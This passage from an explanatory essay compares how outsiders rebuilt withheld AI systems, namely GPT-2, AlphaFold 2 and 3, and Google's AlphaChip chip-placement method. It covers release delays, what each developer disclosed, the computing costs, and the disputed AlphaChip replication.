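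Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests, despite the differences in data. More precisely, according to Shevlane, their model generally scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. Anyone could now download a model roughly as good as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

### What the missing pieces cost

| Part of GPT-2 | What OpenAI disclosed | How the Brown students obtained it |
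|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description and working code | Adapted Grover's similar design |
| Training data | Selection rule, a few filters and a partial sample | Collected and cleaned the pages themselves |
| Training code | Nothing | Adapted Grover's |
| Hyperparameters | Some, but not the learning rates | Kept Grover's almost unchanged |
| Weights | Only those of the smaller models | Trained new ones with about $50,000 of computing |

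The students needed computing power, which a company gave them, and the patience to collect and clean millions of pages, but they did not need a new idea. Leahy's failure shows that the training settings mattered too. The students got these with little effort only because another team had published them in May. OpenAI could withhold its own training code, but it could not control what other laboratories published about similar models.

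### Nine months against six

OpenAI waited 264 days before releasing the full model. OpenGPT-2 appeared after 189 days, so for the last 75 days the public already had access to a slightly weaker version of what OpenAI was withholding. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user was delayed by about 4 to 7 months, depending on which of several models counts as similar enough to GPT-2.

Other developers could have ended the delay sooner. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Some were deliberately following OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, an AI company that normally publishes its models, promised not to release a larger one before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also held back, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news. The six-month delay was therefore partly due to voluntary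 restraint, which might not last if the model were more valuable or the groups less friendly.

OpenAI's defence was that the nine months gave it time to study misuse and gave other people time to prepare. When it released the full model on 5 November, OpenAI cited three main findings in support:

- Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-weight model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Releasing the last model would therefore make fake text only slightly more convincing.
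- A new detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough to use alone.
- OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, although partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Much of this work had begun before OpenGPT-2 appeared. OpenAI already had its research partners and early results from Cornell, and detectors were reaching accuracies in the low to mid-90s. The first six months of withholding the model therefore did give time for some research. The case for withholding it for the last 75 days is weaker. OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its schedule, despite the larger models now available, to show the field a complete staged release. One of its employees admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to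 the decision to release.

The lack of misuse is harder to interpret. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of using GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but it had died down by mid-May, and they saw no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. They could not observe governments or skilled criminal groups. If secrecy had been stopping many people from misusing GPT-2, some misuse should have appeared after 22 August, when OpenGPT-2 was free to download. OpenAI had still seen none by November. Few people may have wanted a model of this quality for such purposes, in which case withholding it prevented little harm.

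Withholding the full model also had a drawback, because people building detectors wanted it too. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI had partly met this objection in May by publishing about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting, so outsiders could train detectors without the weights.

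Cost was the main barrier in 2019, but it has almost disappeared. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that slightly outscores the full GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. The run took about three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips and cost about $73, according to an account quoted in Willison (2026). The same account puts OpenAI's original run at a week and $43,000, about 600 times as much. The $20 run in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) produced only the smallest version of GPT-2. Karpathy used faster chips and methods that other people had published since 2019, so his costs don't show how cheaply the Brown students could have matched GPT-2 at the time.

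## AlphaFold 2 and 3: rebuilding from slides and from pseudocode

Biologists who wanted to copy AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had little more than the slides of a 30-minute talk, whereas the people who copied GPT-2 started from working code for the same design. In May 2024 DeepMind published the next version, AlphaFold 3, with detailed pseudocode but not the code. Outsiders rebuilt something similar both times. Because the same laboratory described the second system much more fully, comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of how much a fuller description helps.

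### The contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA, but measuring its shape can take months or years, so they have long wanted to calculate the shape instead. A contest called CASP tests programs that do this every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, give the teams only the sequences, and score the predictions against the measurements. The usual score, GDT-TS, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts in the right place.

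In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental measurements. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next-best predictions scored below 60. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next-best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington came second in the contest.

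Few people had expected such a large improvement. In August 2020, before the organisers revealed who had made the predictions, one assessor remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Cheating would have been difficult because the measured shapes were not public, so the contest provided very credible evidence that a working method existed.

### What DeepMind showed on 1 December 2020

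Much of the information AlphaFold 2 uses comes from evolution. A search program finds related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one often has to be balanced by a change in the other.

DeepMind's slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), only outline how the network uses these clues. The 2021 paper and its long supplement give the details.

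| Part of AlphaFold 2 | In the slides | Not in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The public databases and the programs that searched them | The prepared training set |
| Main network | A diagram of two tables, one for sequences and one for pairs of amino acids, that repeatedly update each other | The exact operations, and the number of blocks (48) |
| 3D structure | Each amino acid treated as a separate rigid body that the network can move freely | The formula that decides how these bodies influence one another |
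| Training | The whole system learns together, from the input to the final structure | The measure of error, the settings, and the use of the program's own predictions as extra training data |
| Making a prediction | The software for the final clean-up, and the proteins that needed manual help | The code, the weights, and the trick of feeding results back through the whole network |

DeepMind was fairly open about what had gone badly. It mentioned in the slides that one coronavirus protein took manual work to predict well, and that searching the databases worked much better with a whole sequence than with pieces of it. Collins found this kind of practical knowledge missing from the laser papers. DeepMind also promised a peer-reviewed paper and said it was working on "broad access", but gave no date for either.

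Some researchers later thought the talk had contained most of the important ideas. When the paper came out, *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, described the paper's main text as "more or less what we have known for nearly a year" and said the supplement contained a painstaking description of the architecture. But knowing the ideas was not enough to build the system, and nobody outside DeepMind had matched it when the paper came out.

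### Twelve versions of a network

Baker recalled "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics after the talk, according to *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a Nature news story reprinted by Portside. Minkyung Baek, a computational chemist in Baker's laboratory, felt as if she had lost her job, but the presentation also gave her ideas she could not wait to try.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five design properties that they took from the presentation:

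1. AlphaFold 2 reads the alignment itself. Earlier programs read statistics that researchers had calculated from it.
2. It uses *attention*, an operation in which the network works out which other positions matter to each position, however far apart they are in the chain. Earlier programs used convolution, which mainly compares neighbours.
3. It has two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between pairs of amino acids, and passes information back and forth between them.
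4. It adjusts the positions of the atoms directly, with a network that is "equivariant": if the input structure is rotated, the output rotates with it. The network therefore doesn't have to learn each orientation separately.
5. Developers train it from end to end, so that errors in the final positions correct every layer back to the input.

This list left much open, such as how the two tracks should exchange information. "In the absence of a published method", Baek and colleagues tried many arrangements and reported results for twelve. They measured, among other things, how well the network predicted which distant parts of a chain touch. For a protein with *L* amino acids, they took the *L* long-range contacts the network rated most likely and counted how many were real. The table leaves out two of the twelve versions, which added a final 3D stage that did not change this score.

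| Version | Correct contacts |
|---|---|
| Precalculated statistics and convolution | 54% |
| The alignment itself and convolution | 56% |
| The alignment itself and attention | 58% |
| Two tracks, simplest version | 54% |
| Two tracks, with a more direct way of using distances to update the sequences | 58% |
| The same, with a better way of merging new and old information about pairs | 60% |
| The same, with attention partly shared across the related sequences | 62% |
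| The same, with a larger network | 67% |
| Three tracks, with the 3D structure updated before the other two tracks agree | 64% |
| Three tracks, with the 3D structure updated afterwards | 69% |

The simplest two-track network was no better than the old approach and worse than a single track with attention. A group that did not know DeepMind had succeeded with two tracks might well have dropped the idea at that point. Baek and colleagues improved it from 54% to 62% through three changes to the wiring, none of which they could have copied from the slides. Making the network larger then added five points, more than any single change in wiring.

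The third track was their own idea. In AlphaFold 2, as DeepMind had described it, the network works on the 3D structure only after it has finished with the sequences and distances. Baek and colleagues reasoned that all three should inform one another throughout. They also built a two-track network with the 3D stage at the end, which was closer to DeepMind's description. It scored 0.70 on lDDT, a measure of local structural accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while the three-track network, which they named RoseTTAFold, scored 0.77.

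The laboratory could search this way because it had a good automatic test for its results. Biologists have published well over 100,000 measured protein structures, so a program can score any new network against known answers. Other researchers later retrained AlphaFold 2 and found that it reached as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time. A team can therefore reject many bad designs without completing a full training run.

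### Close, but not equal

| Date | Event | Days after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2020 | DeepMind presents AlphaFold 2 | 0 |
| 15 May 2021 | RoseTTAFold enters CAMEO, a continuous public test of prediction servers | 165 |
| 15 June 2021 | The Baker laboratory posts its preprint | 196 |
| 15 July 2021 | Science and Nature publish the two papers, and DeepMind releases its code | 226 |

RoseTTAFold was therefore running in public about five and a half months after the talk. DeepMind's lead was longer than that, because AlphaFold 2 had made its CASP14 predictions between May and July 2020.

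Baek and colleagues found that RoseTTAFold, their copy of AlphaFold 2, was less accurate than the original but clearly beat every other CASP14 entry, including their own. They tested it on the CASP14 proteins after the contest, when the answers were available, although their training data stopped in February 2020. CAMEO tested it blind on 69 medium or hard proteins over five weeks. RoseTTAFold outperformed all the other servers, but AlphaFold 2 was not among them. By the strict definition of delay, nobody matched AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind released it.

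For many users this hardly mattered. Crystallographers, who work out protein shapes from X-ray patterns, often need a fairly accurate guess at the shape before they can interpret their data. Baek and colleagues used RoseTTAFold's predictions to solve four data sets on which this method had failed, one of them for four years. Predictions from their previous program, trRosetta, had not been good enough. Within about a month of its launch, their web server had predicted the shapes of more than 5,000 proteins for around 500 people, according to Portside. RoseTTAFold could also predict how several proteins fit together, although Baek and colleagues had trained it only on single proteins.

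### Old tools, missing details or too few chips?

Few laboratories could have done what Baker's did. It had finished second in the contest with trRosetta and reused much of that system. The laboratory trained RoseTTAFold on an extended version of trRosetta's training set, which contained 208,659 protein chains in 22,922 groups of similar sequences. Like trRosetta, RoseTTAFold predicted distances and angles between amino acids, which the laboratory's own software, PyRosetta, could turn into a full structure.

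The laboratory released two versions of RoseTTAFold. One produced the structure directly from the network, following the idea of end-to-end learning from DeepMind's slides. The other used the laboratory's older tool, PyRosetta, for the last step and was more accurate. Baek and colleagues attributed the difference to memory limits and to the first version's neglect of side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone. They expected the first version to catch up eventually.

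They also drew on public research in machine learning. Other groups had already published the equivariant network and a form of attention that saves memory. Partly shared attention came from a paper published in February 2021, two months after the talk. trRosetta's contribution is difficult to measure. The version with precalculated statistics and convolution, which resembles trRosetta's approach, got 54% of contacts right, so the new ideas and the larger network added 15 points. This comparison does not account for the data, software and years of experience that every version relied on.

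Baek and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap may have existed because their hardware had limited the size of their models, because DeepMind had a better architecture or measure of error, or because it used more computing power for each prediction. Baek also pointed to a lack of expertise, saying, "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab." Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in either project, suspected that DeepMind's engineers and superior computing power explained its success.

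DeepMind had more hardware. Baek and colleagues trained their final network on eight Nvidia V100 chips for about four weeks. At DeepMind, Jumper and colleagues used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, then about four more days for fine-tuning. A TPU v3 chip has two cores and about the same peak speed as a V100, so DeepMind's run took about 64 × 11 = 704 chip-days and Baek's took about 8 × 28 = 224. DeepMind used about three times as much computing for one network. It also trained an earlier network to generate extra data, and five final networks instead of one. Neither figure includes failed experiments, which probably made the difference larger.

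However, more chips cannot be the whole explanation. RoseTTAFold had about 130 million weights, more than AlphaFold 2's roughly 93 million. Both teams trained on fragments of similar length. RoseTTAFold's were up to 260 amino acids long, and AlphaFold 2's were 256 for the main part of training and 384 later.

The 2021 paper also makes one of the suggested causes less likely. During the contest, DeepMind ran the main part of its network several times for each protein, with different random choices. Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate without this, and eight times as fast. *Recycling*, in which the network takes its own output as a new input and improves it, helped markedly. It adds little to the training time, so the Baker laboratory probably had enough computing power to use it. DeepMind also improved accuracy considerably by having a trained network predict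 about 350,000 new structures, keeping the high-confidence predictions, and training a new network on these along with the real structures.

After the details became public, the Baker laboratory adopted several of them. RoseTTAFold2, from 2023, kept the three tracks but added recycling, training examples predicted by AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind's measure of error, as SBGrid's *RoseTTAFold2* summarises. Its developers reported that it equalled AlphaFold 2 on single proteins. This suggests that the missing details had caused a good part of the gap, although the two extra years of work may also have helped.

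### OpenFold and the missing training code

In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for making predictions, but not the training code or the prepared training data. Anyone could run the model, but outsiders could not train it, and this limited what they could study. For example, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* needed to establish whether certain proteins were in AlphaFold 2's training data. Without that data, the paper checked the training list for OpenFold, an independent copy, and assumed that the two were similar.

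OpenFold's developers, at Columbia, Harvard and other institutions, wrote new training code from DeepMind's paper and supplement. They also had to rebuild the training data, which Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenProteinSet*, describe in detail:

1. They took about 140,000 different protein chains with measured structures and computed three alignments for each, using the databases and search programs that DeepMind had named.
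2. They computed another 16 million alignments, one for each group in a large public collection of sequences.
3. They removed alignments that overlapped with others, then those for proteins shorter than 200 or longer than 1,024 amino acids, and finally those with fewer than 200 sequences. This left 270,262.
4. They predicted a structure for each of the remaining proteins, to serve as the extra training examples that DeepMind had made with its own network.

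All the raw data were public, but one alignment could take several hours. The full set took more than four million hours of computing, which would keep 1,000 processors busy for over five months. Training needed only 44 Nvidia A100 chips. The Brown students who copied GPT-2 had also found that public data could take a lot of work to prepare, even when its description was short.

OpenFold came very close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On 90 protein segments from the CASP15 contest, OpenFold had a mean GDT-TS score of 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 had 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the segments. Both scores are much lower than AlphaFold 2's 92.4 from CASP14 because the proteins were different. Ahdritz and colleagues first released their data in June 2022, eleven months after DeepMind's paper.

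The OpenFold team took an important shortcut by using AlphaFold 2's published weights, so this was not a reconstruction from text alone. The team used the weights to make the predictions in the last step, because training a first network just for that would have cost too much. Somebody without the weights would have had to pay for that training as well. The developers also compared OpenFold's results with AlphaFold 2's on the same proteins, and when the results differed, they knew they still had something to fix.

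### AlphaFold 3: the recipe without the program

Abramson, Adler and colleagues published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. The new version predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. It keeps much of AlphaFold 2's main network but replaces the final stage with a diffusion model. This model starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them into position over many steps.

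The supplement set out the network in pseudocode. DeepMind did not release the program or its weights, but offered a website where researchers could make a limited number of predictions a day for non-commercial purposes. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told Nature that the company had to balance scientists' access against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, its drug-development sister company. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter complaining that they could not properly check or build on the work. Within a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

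Several teams released their own models before DeepMind published its code. The Chinese technology company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August and described it as comparable to AlphaFold 3 on common small molecules, nucleic acids and proteins. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had released Protenix by early November. DeepMind published its code on 11 November and gave the weights to academics who applied for them, but it again left out the training code. Six days later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 with training code and a licence that allowed commercial use.

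| System | Released | Days after the paper | Closeness reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 | About 90 to 115 | Comparable on common types of molecule |
| Chai-1 | 9 September 2024 | 124 | 77% on a test of small molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | By early November 2024 | About 180 | Similar on several tests |
| AlphaFold 3's own code | 11 November 2024 | 187 | The original |
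| Boltz-1 | 17 November 2024 | 193 | Similar on several tests |

Chai-1's figure comes from PoseBusters, a benchmark that measures how often a program places a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in a protein. By that measure, the first copy to match AlphaFold 3 took four months. But on FoldBench, an independent 2025 benchmark covering many kinds of molecule, AlphaFold 3 outperformed HelixFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on most tasks, with an especially clear lead in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. The copies may have needed more training. The Boltz-1 team estimated that AlphaFold 3 had used about four times as much computing as Boltz-1.

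The pseudocode was also not quite correct. Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that wrote its own open version, found several apparent mistakes, including one in the formula that sets how much each training example counts. Developers train a diffusion model on structures to which they have added a known amount of noise, *t*. If *s* is the typical spread of the atoms' positions, the published weighting was (*t*² + *s*²)/(*t* + *s*)². The formula in the earlier method on which DeepMind based its own differs by one symbol, with (*t* × *s*)² as the denominator. The published version always gives a value between ½ and 1, so examples with little noise count about as much as those with a lot. The earlier formula gives far more weight to examples with little noise, from which the network learns to place atoms precisely. An engineer who knew the earlier method could spot the mistake, and Ligo published its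 corrections for those who didn't. ByteDance's team also reported correcting errors and settling ambiguous steps.

Open versions have continued to improve. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and the OpenFold developers published a preview of OpenFold3 that October. In early 2026 ByteDance reported that a new version of Protenix outperformed AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests, with a similar model size and the same training data cut-off. Anyone can now download a system about as good as the one DeepMind withheld in May 2024. But the most accurate system may be private again. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins and small molecules. The company published test results but very little about the method, so outsiders now have less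 to work from than after the talk in 2020.

### Slides against pseudocode

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders had | Slides and a short talk | A full paper with pseudocode, and a website for making predictions |
| First well-documented rebuild | RoseTTAFold, 196 days | HelixFold3, within 115 days |
| First match on a published measure before DeepMind's release | None | Chai-1, 124 days |
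| Who rebuilt it | One academic laboratory | Several companies and a university team |
| DeepMind's own code | After 226 days | After 187 days, for non-commercial use |

Outsiders produced a first version sooner, and came closer to the original, from pseudocode than from slides. Baek and colleagues had to discover how to connect the parts of the network and arrived at a different design. The teams of 2024 could mostly follow DeepMind's design, correct its mistakes and concentrate on data and training. This is roughly what we would expect if pseudocode removes most of the search for a method but none of the work of carrying it out.

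Most of the other changes favoured the later teams. Predicting how drugs attach to proteins is commercially valuable, which attracted companies with much more money and hardware than Baker's laboratory. Several teams worked at once, which improved the odds of an early success. They could also use DeepMind's website to compare their predictions with AlphaFold 3's, whereas in 2021 Baker's laboratory had only the predictions from the contest. But AlphaFold 3 was harder to rebuild because it handles many more kinds of molecule.

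The most important difference was probably the starting point. By 2024 anyone could read AlphaFold 2's code, train a similar network with OpenFold's code and download millions of ready-made alignments. AlphaFold 3 reused many of the same parts, so its pseudocode described changes to a system outsiders already knew how to build, and it would have been much less useful to them in December 2020.

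## Google's chip placement method: a published result outsiders could not match

The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 started from pseudocode and came close within months. Google published more about its method for laying out computer chips, with a full paper in Nature in June 2021 and most of the code seven months later. Yet as of November 2025, the group that had tried hardest to repeat the result knew of no published success by anyone outside Google. Outsiders still disagree about whether the rebuild failed because of what Google withheld or because the method was never as good as Google reported.

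### The task and the method

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block may contain a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memory, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. Engineers have to decide where the macros go. A poor arrangement needs long wires, which waste power and delay signals, or crowds too many wires into one area. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) write that engineers spend months arranging a block, partly because design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

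Google's method, which it later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error:

1. A program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
2. The network puts the macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest.
3. A simpler program places the clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
4. The finished layout gets a score, and training makes the choices behind good scores more likely.

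The design software is too slow to evaluate the tens of thousands of layouts that training needs, so the score is a quick estimate. This *proxy cost* is *W* + *λC* + *γD*, where *W* is the estimated wire length, *C* is the congestion of the wires, *D* is the density of the components, and *λ* and *γ* are the weights on congestion and density. A lower proxy cost is better. The estimated wire length for each connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all the connection's endpoints.

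Google first trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its own TPU chips, then for up to six more hours on each new block. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts for five other TPU blocks with layouts by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, a free academic program. On all five blocks, the slowest signal missed its deadline by the least in AlphaChip's layout. AlphaChip's wires were shorter than the engineers' on three of the blocks. The paper gives almost no details of the five blocks, "for confidentiality reasons".

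### The San Diego rebuild

A team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to repeat the work with Google's code. Its senior member, Andrew Kahng, had also helped create RePlAce. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that Google had supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. The team reverse-engineered both the program that placed the standard cells and the one that calculated the proxy cost.

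They also found that the code did not match the paper:

- Mirhoseini and colleagues gave 0.01 for both weights in the proxy cost. The code used 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density, and Google engineers advised 0.5 for both.
- In the paper, the network's map of the circuit includes some indirect connections between components. In the code, it includes only direct ones.
- The paper puts clusters of standard cells at the centres of grid squares, but the code does not require this.
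- The code expected every component to have a position already, supplied by commercial design software. The paper does not mention this step.

Cheng and colleagues tested the code on three public processor designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324). They laid out each design for both an older 45-nanometre and a newer 12-nanometre manufacturing process. The competitors included human experts, a commercial placement program from Cadence, and *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes small random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and sometimes accepts a worse layout because it can lead to a better one later.

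The table gives the length of the final wires as a percentage of the length with Google's code, so anything below 100 beats Google.

| Design and process | Cadence | Annealing | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 83 | 82 | 96 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 63 | 84 | 70 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 83 | 102 | 87 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 87 | 93 | 106 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 59 | 73 | 64 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 82 | 99 | 89 |

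Google's code did better on timing, beating annealing in four of the six cases by one common measure. But on all 17 older public circuits, annealing got a lower proxy cost, the quantity that Google's code is trained to reduce.

Google engineers ran the 45-nanometre Ariane themselves and got a similar training curve and layout, so a mistake in running the code is not an obvious explanation. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, object that this confirmed only one simple example, without the training on earlier chips.

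### The disputed ingredients

Goldie and colleagues argue that Cheng's team in San Diego never ran the published method, so the team's results are weak evidence of how well it works. Cheng's team responded by restoring most of what it had left out. A journal accepted the team's new paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| Ingredient | Google's original | 2023 rebuild | Updated rebuild |
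|---|---|---|---|
| Training on earlier chips | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released weights, and the team's own training |
| Processes generating trial layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on the new block | Up to 6 hours | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm added |

Pre-training, which means training on earlier chips, is the most important omission. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google trains the network on blocks from previous generations before using it on current ones. Goldie and colleagues compare leaving this out to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They report that on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Cheng and colleagues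 had skipped pre-training because Google's code included no scripts for it and Google's documentation reported similar results from scratch. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training needed no special script because it only means running the method on several examples, but outsiders still did not have Google's examples.

Google released pre-trained weights in August 2024. For BlackParrot in a 7-nanometre process, they gave wires 22% shorter than training from scratch. They also let the method handle a design with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed. But for BlackParrot, annealing produced wires 18% shorter than the pre-trained network's, and human experts produced wires 27% shorter. Annealing took about 10 hours on ordinary processors, while Google's method took 58 hours and also used eight graphics processors. For MemPool at 12 nanometres, the pre-trained network slightly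 beat annealing on wire length but did not beat the human experts.

**Computing power and training time.** Goldie and colleagues point out that the 2023 team stopped training too early on all four designs for which it published full training curves. The team had followed Google's instructions, which did not mention training to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. In the updated rebuild, the team doubled the iterations and used almost ten times as many processes to generate layouts, but found that going beyond 256 processes brought little extra speed.

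More training might not help much anyway, because a better proxy cost did not reliably give a better chip. Cheng and colleagues ranked 15 of AlphaChip's layouts by proxy cost and by their final measurements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rankings agreed at 0.26 for wire length and 0.05 for power. Goldie and colleagues reply that such weak links are common in machine learning, and that the comparison left out layouts with poor proxy costs, which made the link look weaker. In the updated rebuild, two runs with identical settings on the same machine could also end differently, one successfully and the other not, which makes the method harder to copy.

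In 2023 the starting positions from the commercial tool seemed to be a serious undisclosed advantage. Cheng and colleagues found that wires came out 7% to 10% shorter with those positions than with every component stacked at a single point. Goldie and colleagues reply that the network never sees the positions, which only help to even out the clusters of standard cells, and that stacking everything at one point ruins the clusters. When they skipped the starting positions on a TPU block, the wire length hardly changed. The updated rebuild supports Google on this point. On a 7-nanometre Ariane, the layout made without the positions had wires about 5% shorter than the one made with them.

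**Private test chips.** Goldie and colleagues say that wires become congested sooner in modern manufacturing processes, so AlphaChip's scoring may need adjusting for older ones. They also accuse the San Diego team of secrecy, because the 12-nanometre designs were proprietary and the team had not supplied the exact 45-nanometre circuits after more than ten requests. For the update, Cheng and colleagues converted Google's one public 7-nanometre circuit, a version of Ariane, into a standard format and published it. On that circuit, annealing produced an estimated wire length 14% shorter than the pre-trained AlphaChip did. Cadence's program did even better, in about a minute.

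### Google's evidence and Markov's objections

Google's best evidence comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU. They argue that a company would not put bad layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to protect a research paper. In 2020, Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Software licences prevented Google from publishing the full comparison. A separate Google team repeated the Nature results before releasing the code. The chipmaker MediaTek has announced that it extended AlphaChip for its own designs.

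Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, finds this unconvincing. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he complained that Google had withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps. In a longer version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks where a mediocre layout does no harm. His best argument is that missing data cannot explain the results of a second group at Google, which had the internal code and the private TPU blocks. This group also found that a well-built version of annealing beat AlphaChip, and that pre-training made little difference.

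Google disputes that group's results too. Goldie and colleagues, who are defending their own invention, say that an internal committee found the draft's conclusions unsupported, and that simple scripts produced much better AlphaChip layouts than the draft reported. They add that Markov was one of the draft's authors, which he did not disclose in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

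Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Goldie and colleagues say a Nature editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum mostly repeats earlier arguments and adds only one more private TPU block. He also accuses Goldie and colleagues of misconduct. They deny it and say Nature's investigation found the accusation to be without merit. The new weights did not satisfy Markov either. Google released them without the circuits it had used for training, so outsiders cannot check whether those included the circuits they use for testing.

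### What a failed rebuild can show

When Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed badly, nobody had reason to conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated, because anyone could download the smaller GPT-2 models and test them on public text. AlphaFold 2 had performed well in a contest whose organisers held the answers. Google, by contrast, had chosen, run and scored AlphaChip's main tests itself, on circuits that nobody else could see.

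A failed rebuild is weak evidence against Google's claim if the rebuild lacked important ingredients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks the claim is equally likely to be sound or overstated. If it is overstated, a rebuild fails 95% of the time. If it is sound, a rebuild that lacks important ingredients still fails 70% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the claim is sound is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95), or 42%, down from 50%. If the rebuild had every ingredient and would fail only 10% of the time when the claim is sound, a failure would cut that chance to about 10%.

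By this reasoning, the updated rebuild is stronger evidence than the 2023 one, because each restored part of the method removes a possible explanation for the failure to match Google's result. The update makes it hard to believe that AlphaChip is generally better than annealing or human experts on public designs. It is weaker evidence about Google's own chips. A network trained on earlier TPUs may well do better on the next TPU than on an unrelated processor, and in that case outsiders could not match the result because they lacked Google's private data. The Nature paper would then describe a real result, but one much narrower than a general advance in chip design.

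The uncertainty also makes it impossible to say how long outsiders were delayed. By November 2025, they had gone 53 months without matching Google's claimed result, more than twice as long as the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 took. That period counts as a delay only if the claim is sound, because an overstated claim would leave no such result to match.

Two tests could settle most of the argument. In the first, neutral organisers would prepare new circuits in a modern process and keep them secret, as the organisers of the protein contest do. Google would enter AlphaChip, with whatever pre-training it liked, against the best annealing and commercial programs. In the second, a referee with access to Google's five original TPU blocks would run the same rival programs on them. If AlphaChip won both tests, the San Diego team must have missed something. If it won only on the TPU blocks, its advantage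 would depend on Google's data or something peculiar to Google's chips. If it lost both, Google had overstated the result, probably by comparing AlphaChip with weak rivals.

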